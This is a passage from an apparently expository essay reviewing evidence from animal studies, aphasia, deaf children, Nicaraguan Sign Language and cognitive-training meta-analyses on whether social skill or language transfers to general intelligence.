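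Other studies support both sides. *Why big brains?* (2021) reports that diet was the most consistent predictor of brain size in primates, but that two measures of sociality were also linked to it. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, found that most social and ecological variables in primates fall along a single dimension, so it is hard to credit one group over the other. Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, in *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*, combined results from many species and found that sociality and cognition were positively related overall.

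Most octopuses, squid and cuttlefish live short, largely solitary lives, which makes them a useful contrast. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) compared 79 species. They found larger brains in species living in shallower water and on the seafloor, where there is more food and the surroundings are more complex, but no relationship between brain size and measures of sociality. A rich social life is therefore not necessary for a large brain, though it may still have mattered in primates.

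These correlations cannot establish what caused brains to grow. Large groups may favour large brains, large brains may allow large groups, or a rich food supply may support both. Brain size is also only a rough measure of ability, although *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) notes that both the social and the ecological theories assume whole-brain volume is a good measure of overall cognitive ability. Even if social competition did enlarge primate brains, it did so through genetic selection over millions of years. This does not show that an individual who practised predicting others would become better at unrelated tasks.

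### A model of human brain growth

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, used a mathematical model to try to identify what caused human brain size to evolve. Each simulated female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. The brain uses a lot of energy, but it lets her acquire and remember skills for getting more. She faces four kinds of challenge, and the way she divides her energy over her life evolves in response. The researchers tried many mixtures of challenges to find the one that produced brains and bodies of human size.

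| Challenge | Example | Share in the best fit for humans | Usual effect of a larger share on brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Finding food alone | 60% | Increase |
| Cooperative | Finding food with a partner | 30% | Decrease |
| Competition between individuals | Taking food from a rival | About 0% | Depends on how quickly the returns to skill diminish |
| Competition between groups | Two partners against two rivals | 10% | Usually a decrease |

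The percentages are shares of the challenges that individuals face, so the 30% for cooperation does not mean that cooperation caused 30% of the brain's growth. Cooperation made brains smaller, because an individual could rely on her partner's skill and put less energy into her own. Competition between individuals sometimes produced larger brains, but with bodies smaller than a modern human's. In some mixtures of challenges, competition made food so hard to get that a larger brain was no longer worth growing, and individuals put their energy into early reproduction. Humphrey had expected the ratchet to stop when social life took too much time, but in this model an arms race could collapse.

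The model is evidence against one version of the social hypothesis, in which the reward for outwitting others is energy. It provides little evidence about whether social skill becomes general ability, because it assumes from the start that skill is general, with each individual using a single skill level for every challenge.

Human-sized brains appeared only when additional skill kept bringing substantial returns. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have made this possible, since young people who can learn from everyone around them do not run out of useful things to learn. Ecological problems may therefore have favoured large brains in humans because humans could learn the solutions from one another.

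### General factors in animals

Researchers can also study whether individual members of a species differ in general ability. In people, the general factor usually explains around 40% of the variation in test scores. Burkart and colleagues concluded that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence in those animals, but warned that a statistical factor might have another explanation and that researchers had done too little to rule this out in primates.

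Van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that a general factor could arise without any general ability at the beginning. In their theory, mental processes start out independent and help each other as an individual develops. A better memory, for example, might help a child learn words, and knowing more words might help the child remember things. After years of this, a child who is good at one thing will tend to be good at others. If the theory is right, some skills could contribute more than others, but we can't tell which ones just from the existence of a general factor.

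Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018), in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, describe a study that connects general ability to social life. They tested wild Australian magpies from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds on self-control, memory for places, learning an association, and reversing it when the rule changed. None of these four tests measured social skill. Scores on all four correlated, and birds from larger groups had higher general scores. Differences in food intake, body size, fear of new objects and time spent on the tasks did not explain the result.

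Ashton and colleagues also tested young birds 100, 200 and 300 days after they left the nest, and the relationship with group size emerged as the birds grew older. This suggests that living in a group affects development, which makes the study more relevant to bridge domains than a comparison of brain sizes. But nobody assigned the birds to groups at random, so birds in large groups may have differed in other ways. The study also does not show how group living might have helped the birds. They might have practised predicting one another, or simply had more to keep track of.

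### Children, apes and culture

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tests covered space, quantities, and cause and effect, while the social tests covered learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what another individual saw or intended. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tests but much better on the social ones.

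Herrmann and colleagues proposed the cultural intelligence hypothesis, that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others. If humans simply had more of every mental ability, one might expect the children to lead on both kinds of test. A child with special skills for learning from others can acquire the tools, words and methods that earlier generations developed, and so eventually gets far ahead of other apes on physical problems too. If this is right, social skill would lead to general competence by the access route.

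The experimenters were human, so only the apes had to deal with another species, which may have exaggerated the children's lead on the social tests. The children had also spent more than two years among people who talked to them and showed them things, so their lead may not have been wholly innate. The study tested children at only one age, so it could not show that social skill caused their later progress.

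Burkart and colleagues favour a version of the hypothesis that also applies to other animals. They argue that general ability is risky when an animal must find every solution for itself, but more useful when it has good opportunities to learn from others. A skill learned this way can become fast and automatic with practice, so an adult may seem to have a built-in module for something it acquired through general learning.

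Basava and colleagues describe a formal model in which large brains can evolve through either social or solitary learning. A larger brain uses more energy but stores more useful knowledge, which an animal can discover for itself or learn from others. Under most conditions, the simulated animals relied mainly on their own discoveries, as octopuses presumably do. Social learning became dominant when animals could copy accurately enough, and theory of mind might improve copying by revealing what a demonstrator is trying to do. Extreme reliance on social learning also required access to individuals who knew different amounts. On this account, theory of mind is much more valuable to an animal whose companions know things worth learning.

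### A general growth in capacity

*Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) argues that humans became intelligent through an increase in information capacity, which is how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. Cantlon and Piantadosi link this increase to a greater density of neurons in the human cortex. They reject theories that credit one special skill, which they call "silver bullets". Different researchers have proposed theory of mind, grammar, imitation and reasoning about relations as that skill, and they cannot all be right. A special mechanism for grammar also would not obviously explain mathematics or tool use.

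The theory predicts that other animals will have some success even at skills thought to be uniquely human, but will fall behind as tasks demand more information. In one experiment that Cantlon and Piantadosi cite, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-stage and two-stage solutions to a puzzle box by watching others, but only children aged three and four learned the three-stage one. Other primates also show simpler forms of theory of mind, teaching and cooperation. In children, theory of mind develops gradually and depends on experience, which one would not expect of a ready-made mechanism.

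The theory also predicts that a small increase in capacity can produce an ability that looks entirely new. An animal that can hold only two items in mind would struggle to learn a rule that relates three, no matter how many examples it saw. If it could hold three, it could learn the rule and then use it to learn other rules.

Herrmann and colleagues' results are hard for this theory to explain, since greater capacity should have helped the children with physical problems as well. A defender could reply that the social tests happened to require more information, or that two-and-a-half-year-olds have not yet had time to turn their capacity into skill. Cantlon and Piantadosi also point out that humans have advantages in object memory, cognitive control and the speed of simple learning, which a purely social theory does not predict.

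If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, social skill and general competence rose together in evolution because both depend on capacity, and neither theory of mind nor language was the original source of human general intelligence. Either could still help an individual use that capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that their view is compatible with versions of the cultural hypothesis that emphasise learning and memory.

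### Language as a link between abilities

In *The Prehistory of the Mind* (1996), the archaeologist Steven Mithen proposed that earlier humans had largely separate intelligences for social life, the natural world and making things. Neanderthals, for example, knew a great deal about animals and were skilled at making stone tools, but Mithen saw little sign that they designed different tools for hunting different animals. He argued that language first served social purposes, and that once people also began to talk about animals and tools, they began to combine ideas from the separate intelligences. The maker of an ivory figure from Ice Age Germany, which has a human body and a lion's head, had to think about people, animals and carving together.

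On this theory, language makes a mind more general by connecting skills it already has. Cantlon and Piantadosi agree that connections matter, because better social reasoning or tool use helps little if the results cannot reach memory and learning. But they attribute the connections to capacity rather than language. Evidence for general factors in rodents and other primates also suggests that animals without language may not have such separate abilities to connect.

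Archaeology also provides only indirect evidence about how minds were organised. Wooden tools rot, and a small population may fail to invent or preserve a technique that its members could have understood. Spoken language leaves no remains, so it is hard to date its arrival relative to changes in tools or art. Researchers can test the claim more directly by checking whether living people who have lost language can still combine different kinds of knowledge.

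## Evidence from people with little or no language

Language could matter to other kinds of thinking in two ways. Adults might think with it, so that someone who lost it could no longer do arithmetic or work out what a friend believes. Or children might need it to develop those abilities, which could then work without it. Evidence on the first possibility comes from adults who lost language through brain damage, and evidence on the second comes from deaf children who encounter language late.

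### Adults who have lost language

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. In severe cases, people can neither form sentences nor understand them. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with severe aphasia who had lost his grammar but could still pass a false-belief task. They showed him a familiar container with something unexpected inside, and he understood that a person who had not looked inside would expect the usual contents. Children do not usually pass such tasks until about age four.

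A sceptic could say that the man had kept just the grammar needed to reason about beliefs. English usually reports a belief with a complement clause, a sentence inside another sentence, such as "the box is empty" in "Tom thinks the box is empty". Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning*, tested a patient called PH whose language difficulties extended to complement clauses. PH made almost no mistakes on ordinary false-belief tasks and did well on a wordless task about second-order beliefs, such as what Tom thinks Mary believes.

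Arithmetic seems to have even more in common with grammar, because the order and grouping of the parts change the meaning in both. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men in their fifties, known as S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had extensive damage to the left side of the brain. When the men had to match a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" to one of two pictures, they scored between 32 and 49 out of 100, no better than guessing. Yet they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59. They got 35 to 40 out of 40 subtractions of this kind right, and 34 to 38 out of 40 divisions.

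The men could also handle brackets. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24. Each man solved between 43 and 52 of 64 such problems, and only seven of their 52 combined mistakes came from working from left to right. In another test, the researchers asked for a number between two whole numbers, then for progressively bigger numbers that were still below the upper limit. S.O.'s answers included 2.9, 2.99, 2.995, 2.997, 2.999 and 2.9999.

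The three men were probably not doing the sums in words. When they had to label a pile of counters, S.O. wrote the correct number word only 14% of the time and P.R. only 19%, but all three wrote the correct digits every time.

However, none of the three had lost language completely. They could match most single words to pictures, and S.O. could usually tell whether a written sentence was grammatical, though he could not work out who had killed whom. The results are therefore better evidence about grammar than about words. All three had learned arithmetic decades before they fell ill, and S.O. had been a university professor with advanced mathematical training. Varley and colleagues accept that grammar might help a child learn mathematics even if an adult can do mathematics without it.

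Three men are too few to estimate how often arithmetic survives aphasia. But even one clear case of a person who can calculate without working grammar is strong evidence against the claim that calculation always requires it.

### The language network

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) uses cases like these, along with brain imaging, to argue that language mainly serves communication and reflects the sophistication of human thought instead of producing it. Piantadosi also co-developed the theory that human intelligence came from a growth in information capacity.

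The imaging studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging, which estimates how active each part of the brain is. Researchers locate a person's language network, a set of areas mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, by comparing brain activity while the person reads or listens to sentences with activity during a similar task without language. These areas respond most strongly to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words, and least to lists of made-up words. They respond to speech, writing and signing alike. The researchers then measure the same areas during other tasks. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the areas show little activity during arithmetic, formal logic, reading computer code and thinking about what other people believe, all of which engage other parts of the brain.

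Pictures of events are a partial exception. The language network does respond when people judge what is happening in them, though less than it does to sentences about the same events. Yet people with aphasia do as well as other adults on a wordless version of the task. A brain area can therefore be active during a task without being necessary for it, so studies of patients are better evidence than brain scans about what thinking requires.

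In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, a published reply, Watumull argues that language creates thoughts and does not merely express them. He thinks people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. His argument draws on aesthetics and a theory of grammar, but it does not explain why people with severe aphasia can still reason. A defender could say that a deeper language system survives in these patients, but would then have to explain how anyone could tell if it were missing.

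Another objection is that language may use many brain areas outside the network that these scans pick out. "Language is widely distributed throughout the brain" raises this objection, and Fedorenko and colleagues have published a response. If the objection is right, low activity in the network does not prove that a person is thinking without language. This would weaken the imaging evidence but would not affect the patients' test results.

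Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that good language does not guarantee good thinking. People with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome often have an intellectual disability despite near-typical vocabulary and grammar, and some people with brain damage speak normally but struggle to solve problems. This suggests that mastering language is not enough for general competence. Language may still have helped these people, because nobody knows how well they would have reasoned without it.

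Brain imaging provides less evidence about childhood. The networks for language and reasoning are already separate by about age four, so older children are unlikely to reason with their language network. But Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what happens in these areas between six months and three years, because toddlers are hard to scan. Children learn their first words and sentences during that period, when language would have its best chance to shape other abilities.

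### Deaf children and false beliefs

Most deaf children have hearing parents who do not know a sign language, and some of these children have little access to any language for years. Deaf children with deaf parents who sign have a full language from birth. Comparing the two groups is informative because they differ mainly in how early they could take part in conversation.

*Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews three decades of this research. The research began when Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave two versions of the Sally and Anne task to 26 deaf Australian children with an average age of ten and a half. Only 35% passed both, although the children's non-verbal intelligence was in the typical range. The two children with signing parents did well, so Peterson and Siegal ran a larger comparison with three false-belief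 tasks.

| Group | Number of children | Average age | Average number of tasks passed, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf, with another deaf signer at home | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Deaf, using spoken language, with less severe hearing loss | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Deaf, signing, from hearing families | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
| Hearing preschoolers | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |
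| Autistic | 22 | 9 years 6 months | 1.59 |

Signing children from hearing families did worse than hearing children half their age. The three deaf groups did not differ reliably in non-verbal intelligence or in their teachers' ratings of their current language. This suggests that the signing children from hearing families did worse because they had missed conversation earlier. Teachers' ratings on a five-point scale are crude, though, and may have hidden real differences in language.

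*Language and theory of mind* (Schick, Villiers and Hoffmeister, 2007) confirmed the delay in a much larger group of 176 deaf children aged about four to eight. Those with hearing parents were behind whether they used spoken English or American Sign Language, while those with deaf parents did as well as hearing children of the same age. Vocabulary and understanding of complement clauses each predicted success, even on tasks that used few words, so the delay is unlikely to come only from difficulty following the experimenter's questions.

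School also appears to matter. Meristo and colleagues studied older children in Estonia and Sweden who had all learned to sign from birth. Those whose schools relied mainly on speech and lip-reading did worse on theory-of-mind tasks than those whose schools taught in both signed and spoken language. The two groups had only 11 and 13 children, who were not randomly assigned to schools. Still, the result fits the view that children go on learning about minds through conversations they can follow.

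Hearing children with language difficulties show a similar pattern. *Children with language impairment have more difficulties understanding Theory of Mind* (Aalborg University, 2016) summarises a meta-analysis by Kristine Kahr Nilsson and Kristine Jensen de López, which combined 17 studies with 745 children aged 4 to 12. Children with a language impairment scored almost one standard deviation below others of the same age on theory of mind, which would put the average child with an impairment at about the 16th percentile of a typical group.

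Some deaf children who are late to develop theory of mind catch up. *The development of theory of mind in deaf children* (Russell, Hosie and colleagues) found that 13- to 16-year-olds passed theory-of-mind tests more often than younger deaf children, and concluded that the ability was delayed rather than permanently missing. *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children* (Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2020) found a related delay in the brain. In typical development, one area on the right side of the brain gradually responds more selectively to stories about what people think. In children who had learned American Sign Language late, this area was about as selective as in younger children who had a similar number of years of language.

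### A new sign language in Nicaragua

Children who start learning a language late usually still learn a complete one, which makes it difficult to know what would happen if they never did. In Nicaragua, deaf children began to create a sign language in the 1970s, after new schools brought them together. The first users' version was fairly simple, and later children made it richer. As a result, some deaf adults had spent decades among other people while using a language with few signs for thinking or knowing.

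In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) followed a small group of adult and adolescent signers for two years. Their test, described in Scientific American, needed very little language. A series of pictures shows two boys putting a toy under a bed. One boy leaves, and the other moves the toy. The signer then chooses between a picture of the first boy returning to look under the bed and one of him looking in the new place.

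The adults who had grown up with the early version used few signs for mental states and generally failed the test, despite twenty or more years of dealing with other people. Over the two years, some of them learned more of these signs and also did better on the test. Because the same people improved, a fixed difference between older and younger signers, such as the schools they attended as children, cannot explain the change. But something else may have changed along with their vocabulary. For example, they may have spent more time with younger signers and learned from watching them as well as from the new signs.

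Some deaf Nicaraguans never learned the country's shared sign language and communicate with their families through gestures they invented, called homesign. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, report that homesigners over the age of 25 could tell what another person could see but had limited understanding of false beliefs. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (2017) reports that homesigners also understood when a photograph no longer matched the scene it showed. They could therefore understand that a picture may be wrong about the world, even if they had trouble applying the same idea to a person's beliefs.

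In *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects*, Begby doubts that failing such tests proves a real deficit. He argues that researchers should weigh the failures against how the same people behave in everyday life, where they often seem to understand others well. In the homesign study, some hearing Spanish speakers who had never been to school also failed. They had a full language, so the tests may partly measure how used someone is to answering this kind of question. The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* also warns against equating the two. The Nicaraguan evidence best supports the narrower claim that language helps people reason explicitly about mistaken beliefs.

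### How language might teach children about beliefs

The link between language and false-belief understanding extends beyond unusual cases. *Language and Theory of Mind* (Milligan, Astington and Dack, 2007) combined 104 studies covering 8,891 children under seven. Children with better language did better on false-belief tasks, even after controlling for age. Early language also predicted later false-belief success more strongly than early false-belief success predicted later language.

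This is what we would expect if language helped theory of mind more than theory of mind helped language. The evidence is modest, though, because most three-year-olds fail false-belief tasks, so their scores vary too little to predict much. Parents who talk more might also help children with both skills. Researchers have tried to settle the question by training children in one skill and testing them on the other.

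If language does help, it might simply give children more information. Children can't see beliefs, but they often hear people mention them. A child who hears "Granny missed her appointment because she thought it was Tuesday" learns both what happened and why. This would be an example of access, since the child learns about minds from what other people say.

de Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, argue that grammar itself also contributes. "Tom thinks the box is empty" can be true even when "the box is empty" is false, so a complement clause lets a speaker put a false statement inside a true one. A picture can't easily do this. Children may learn the pattern first from verbs of speech, because they can check what someone said against the facts. A child who hears "You said you fed the dog, but you didn't" has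 a model for understanding "You thought you had fed the dog".

To test whether children understand complement clauses, researchers might show them a woman who says she has found her slipper when she has really found a mouse, then ask what she said she had found. Three-year-olds tend to answer "a mouse", although the experimenter has just told them what she said. de Villiers and de Villiers gave 258 children aged three to five tests of this kind, as well as tests of vocabulary and inhibitory control, which is the ability to hold back an obvious response. At the start, all three skills were related to success on false-belief tasks. Several months later, understanding complement clauses had the largest direct link to success, while earlier vocabulary and inhibitory control contributed indirectly.

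However, the slipper question resembles a false-belief task because the child has to set aside what is really there, and this shared demand might explain the correlation. A Dutch study avoided the problem by asking children to report what people had said without revealing whether it was true, and found no relationship with false-belief reasoning. An English study that also avoided any conflict with the truth did find one. Cantonese also poses a problem for the theory, because it barely marks complement clauses and children who speak it do not seem to need them to understand false beliefs.

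PH could reason about beliefs without complement clauses, but such clauses may still help children learn to do so. A stroke that destroys a person's language need not destroy what she learned by talking about beliefs as a child, just as an adult who learned to add by counting on her fingers can still add without them. Siegal, Varley and Want (2001) made a related observation in *Mind over grammar*, which compared adults with aphasia and deaf children. Adults with aphasia can reason without grammar, while some deaf children know grammar and still fail to reason about beliefs. Conversation and experience must therefore contribute something that grammar alone does not.

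Children can develop much of their thinking without language. Fedorenko and colleagues note that people who grew up with little language can learn mathematics, reason about relations and learn a great deal about the world, though often later than others. They attribute much of the harm of growing up this way to the loss of an important source of information. This suggests that language helps largely by giving people access to information, at least when learning what others already know.

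### Combining different kinds of knowledge

Mithen proposed that language connected separate intelligences as humans evolved. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has made a similar proposal about individual people. She argues that infants and other animals have separate systems for representing things like objects, numbers and the shape of their surroundings, and that language lets people combine these representations. For example, the phrase "left of the blue wall" combines a direction with a colour.

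She and her colleagues tested this in a rectangular room. Suppose someone hides a toy in a corner with a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right. After spinning around with their eyes closed, people who rely only on the shape of the room cannot tell this corner from the one diagonally opposite. If one wall is blue, its colour distinguishes the two corners. Rats and toddlers in these experiments often searched both corners equally, but adults went to the correct one.

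In *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) asked adults to do the task while repeating a recorded passage aloud, word by word. This kept their language system busy, and they began to search both corners, as toddlers do. Clapping along to a rhythm did not have this effect. The researchers concluded that adults need language to combine the colour of the wall with the shape of the room.

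In *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?* (Ratliff and Newcombe, 2008), adults who received clear instructions about the task beforehand could use the coloured wall even while repeating speech. A spatial task that competed for their attention disrupted them at least as much as the speech did. There may therefore be a simpler explanation for why adults in the earlier experiment failed to use the wall: they were distracted and did not know what to look for. Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that aphasia undermines the proposal that reorientation requires language, because people with severe aphasia can still find their way around.

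Language may nevertheless help people develop this ability. In 2010, Pyers, Spelke and others tested Nicaraguan signers in their twenties and thirties on two tasks that involved finding a hidden object. Memory Key's *Language helps people solve spatial problems* reports that the younger signers, who had a more complex form of the language, did better than the older ones. National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought* quotes Pyers as saying that the skills involved depend crucially on language. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the two groups also differed in age and upbringing. If language did cause the difference, the result could still be consistent with the evidence from aphasia, because the people with aphasia had learned to find their way before they lost language, whereas the older signers lacked the more complex form while they were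 learning.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner has a different idea about how language could make a mind more flexible. She studies analogy, which means noticing that two situations share a pattern of relations even though the things in them differ. For example, in the old textbook picture of the atom, electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun. Gentner argues that words for relations, such as "same", "above" or "bigger", encourage children to notice these patterns. If so, language would be a plausible bridge domain, because learners can use analogies to apply what they know about one subject to another.

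Loewenstein and Gentner (2005) tested the idea in *Relational language and the development of relational mapping*. Preschool children watched an experimenter put a card in one of three places on a box, then looked for a matching card in the same place on a second box. Some children heard where the card was going, in words such as "on", "in" or "under", while others heard only "here". Those who heard the spatial words did better, and they kept their advantage two days later, when the experimenter no longer used the words. But finding a card on a second box is much simpler than applying an idea from physics to economics. People who grew up with little language can also learn to reason about relations, so words may make such reasoning easier to learn without being the only way to learn it.

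## Evidence from training people in one skill

Teachers long defended Latin and geometry by arguing that they trained the mind as a whole. A pupil who had learned to watch the endings of Latin words would supposedly pay closer attention to everything else. The psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth tested this idea in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). They measured several skills, trained people in one, and then measured all the skills again, a method researchers still use.

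In one experiment, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. A thousand or more guesses made them better at judging rectangles of the shape they had practised on, but all except one improved less on other shapes. The exception had noticed that they tended to guess too low, and could correct for this with any shape.

People's ability was uneven even within the range they had practised. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 for areas of 42. A single gap like this could be luck, but four of the six sets of results had too many large gaps for luck to explain.

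Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads only where two tasks share "identical elements". For example, someone who knows what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can use that knowledge to judge the area of a triangle. If so, near transfer should be common and far transfer rare. But bridge domains could still exist, because some skills may have elements that turn up in a great many tasks, as words do.

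Thorndike and Woodworth also recognised a limit of their experiments, which measured how well people did on a new task rather than how quickly they could learn it. Training might not make someone better at a new task on the first day but still help them improve faster. Most later trials have the same limit, which matters a great deal for skills such as reading.

### Chess, music and memory training

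Many schools and companies have hoped that demanding activities would improve thinking in general. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined ten meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) covering 332 samples and 21,968 people. Some of these people had learned chess or music, some had played video games, and others had trained their working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

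The researchers measured the benefit of training as

g ≈ (gain of the trained group − gain of the control group) / standard deviation before training

The average benefit on far-transfer tests, such as tests of reasoning or school subjects, was a g of 0.12 before any corrections. On an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15, that would be a little under two points.

Even this small benefit may not come from the training. Suppose half the children in a school take chess lessons while the rest carry on as usual. If the chess players then do better in mathematics, chess may have helped them, but so may an enthusiastic teacher, the excitement of a new activity, or the expectation of doing well. To account for these other influences, researchers can use an active control group, in which the other children do something equally absorbing. Sala and colleagues generally counted a control group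 as active only if its activity was engaging and mentally demanding, so watching videos did not qualify.

Published studies can also exaggerate a benefit because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results. This is a serious problem when studies are small. The typical trial had about 20 people in each group, and a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the benefit is about 12 IQ points or more. Positive results from small trials are therefore often due to chance.

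To correct for this, Sala and colleagues looked at whether less precise studies reported larger benefits. One of their methods fits the line

g = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

The standard error is larger in smaller studies, so b₀ estimates the effect in a study with no sampling error. The table shows the average far-transfer benefit before and after these corrections.

| Training | All studies | Active controls only | Active controls, corrected for publication bias | Samples with active controls |
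|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, typically developing children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 27 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 25 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 18 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3 |
| All ten meta-analyses | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 134 |

The correction for publication bias leans towards zero, since Sala and colleagues usually chose the estimate closest to zero when they found no clear sign of a benefit. But active controls alone had reduced the average to 0.04, so the overall conclusion does not depend much on that choice. The result for action video games depends on it more, because active controls made no difference there and only the correction removed the benefit.

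The evidence on chess is weaker than the final column of estimates suggests. With only three actively controlled samples, the 95% confidence interval before the correction ran from −0.15 to 0.25, so a modest benefit is still possible. Sala and colleagues argue that chess should be treated like the other programmes because the differences between programmes are no larger than chance would produce. That is reasonable, but with so few good chess studies, a real difference would be hard to detect.

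Near transfer was more robust. With active controls and the correction, working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.19 on average, and by more in children. If training had enlarged people's working memory, they should also have improved at reasoning, which depends on it. Because their reasoning did not improve, Sala and colleagues think the trainees had probably just become better at a certain type of memory task. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) found the same lack of far transfer in 50 studies of a commercial memory-training programme.

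These results are strong evidence against the idea that any sufficiently difficult activity improves mental ability in general. They are less informative about skills that take years to acquire and become useful gradually, because the trials lasted weeks or months and the meta-analysis used only tests taken immediately after training.

### Learning to program

Computer programming looks like a more promising source of far transfer. A programmer has to break a problem into steps, state each one exactly, and find out why when the result is wrong. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2019) combined 539 results from 105 studies and found an average benefit of 0.49 standard deviations. The benefit was 0.75 for near transfer and 0.47 for far transfer, which included gains in mathematics and creative thinking.

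Studies with active controls found smaller benefits, as did unpublished studies, so the overall figure of 0.49 is not comparable with the zero that Sala and colleagues reached after their corrections. The uncorrected figures for far transfer are a better comparison, at 0.47 for programming and about 0.12 for the other activities. Programming still seems to transfer better, though part of the difference may come from how researchers chose and classified the tests.

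Identical elements could explain much of the remaining benefit. A child who programs a cartoon turtle to draw a square has to use lengths and angles, and writing any program involves variables. Better marks in mathematics would then be nearer transfer than they appear. School achievement and literacy benefited least, which also suggests that programming does not improve all thinking equally.

### Teaching children about beliefs

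Theory of mind is easier to study through training than language is, because researchers can teach it to young children in a few sessions. They can also test whether language training helps children understand beliefs, which studies of deaf children could not establish directly.

In 2003, Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello gave 138 three-year-olds one of four kinds of training. One group talked about misleading objects, such as a pen that looked like a flower, using sentences with complement clauses to say what they had thought each object was and what it turned out to be. The other groups discussed the objects without such sentences, practised the sentences without misleading objects, or saw the objects with almost no talk. The first group improved most on false-belief tasks. Discussion alone and sentence practice alone also helped, but seeing the objects with almost no talk did not.

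Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg reported a similar experiment in the same year. They taught one group of preschool children to understand false beliefs, another to use complement clauses, and a third to use relative clauses, as in "the boy who has red hair". Training in complement clauses also improved children's understanding of false beliefs, but training in false beliefs did not improve their use of complement clauses.

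These experiments are stronger evidence than the correlations in deaf children because the researchers randomly assigned children to each type of training. They show that a few sessions of the right kind of talk can speed up the development of an ability that most children acquire anyway within a year or two. But they do not show that complement clauses are necessary, since children in Lohmann and Tomasello's study also benefited from discussion without them.

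Daniela Kloo and Josef Perner (2003) tested whether training in theory of mind transfers to a less social task. The task was a game in which a child sorts cards by colour and then has to sort the same cards by shape. Three-year-olds often keep sorting by colour even though they can repeat the new rule. Training in either card sorting or understanding false beliefs improved children's performance on the other.

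Although the sorting game has nothing to do with other people, Kloo and Perner thought that it and the false-belief task both required children to see that one thing can have two conflicting descriptions. A card may be "a red one" under one rule and "a car" under another, just as a marble can be in the basket according to Sally and in the box according to Anne. If they were right, the tasks share an element in Thorndike and Woodworth's sense. That would make this nearer transfer than it first appears, and there would be no reason to expect the same training to help with tasks that lack the shared element.

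In a meta-analysis of 45 experiments with 1,529 children, Stefan Hofmann and colleagues (2016) found that theory-of-mind training improved theory of mind by 0.75 standard deviations. This shows that children can learn the skill, but the tests measured what the training had taught. Serena Lecce and colleagues (2014) found somewhat wider effects in preschool children, who also learned more about how memory works, though that is still knowledge about minds.

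The results for autistic people are less encouraging. Sue Fletcher-Watson and colleagues (2014) reviewed 22 randomised trials and concluded that participants could learn theory of mind, or skills that lead to it, but found little evidence that the gains lasted or carried over to other settings. None of these trials shows that better theory of mind helps a child with mathematics or unfamiliar puzzles. It might still help children learn more from teachers over several years, but a brief training study could not detect such an effect.

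### Skills that take years to learn

Researchers can't ethically assign some children to grow up without school or reading. They instead study people who received different amounts of education for reasons unrelated to their ability, or they follow people over time.

| Design | Comparison | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People whom chance assigns to different training | Training is usually brief, and expectations differ if the controls are passive |
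| Natural experiment | People who received more or less schooling because of a law or a birthday | The law or birthday may have affected them in other ways |
| Twin difference | Identical twins who grew up together but differ in a skill | Something may have helped one twin with both skills |
| Longitudinal model | People whose early scores in one skill may predict later gains in another | Other causes and errors of measurement can look like an effect |

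A randomised trial provides the best evidence about cause, but it may miss the benefits of years of practice. The other designs can follow people for much longer, though they require more assumptions about why those people differed in the first place.

### A year of school

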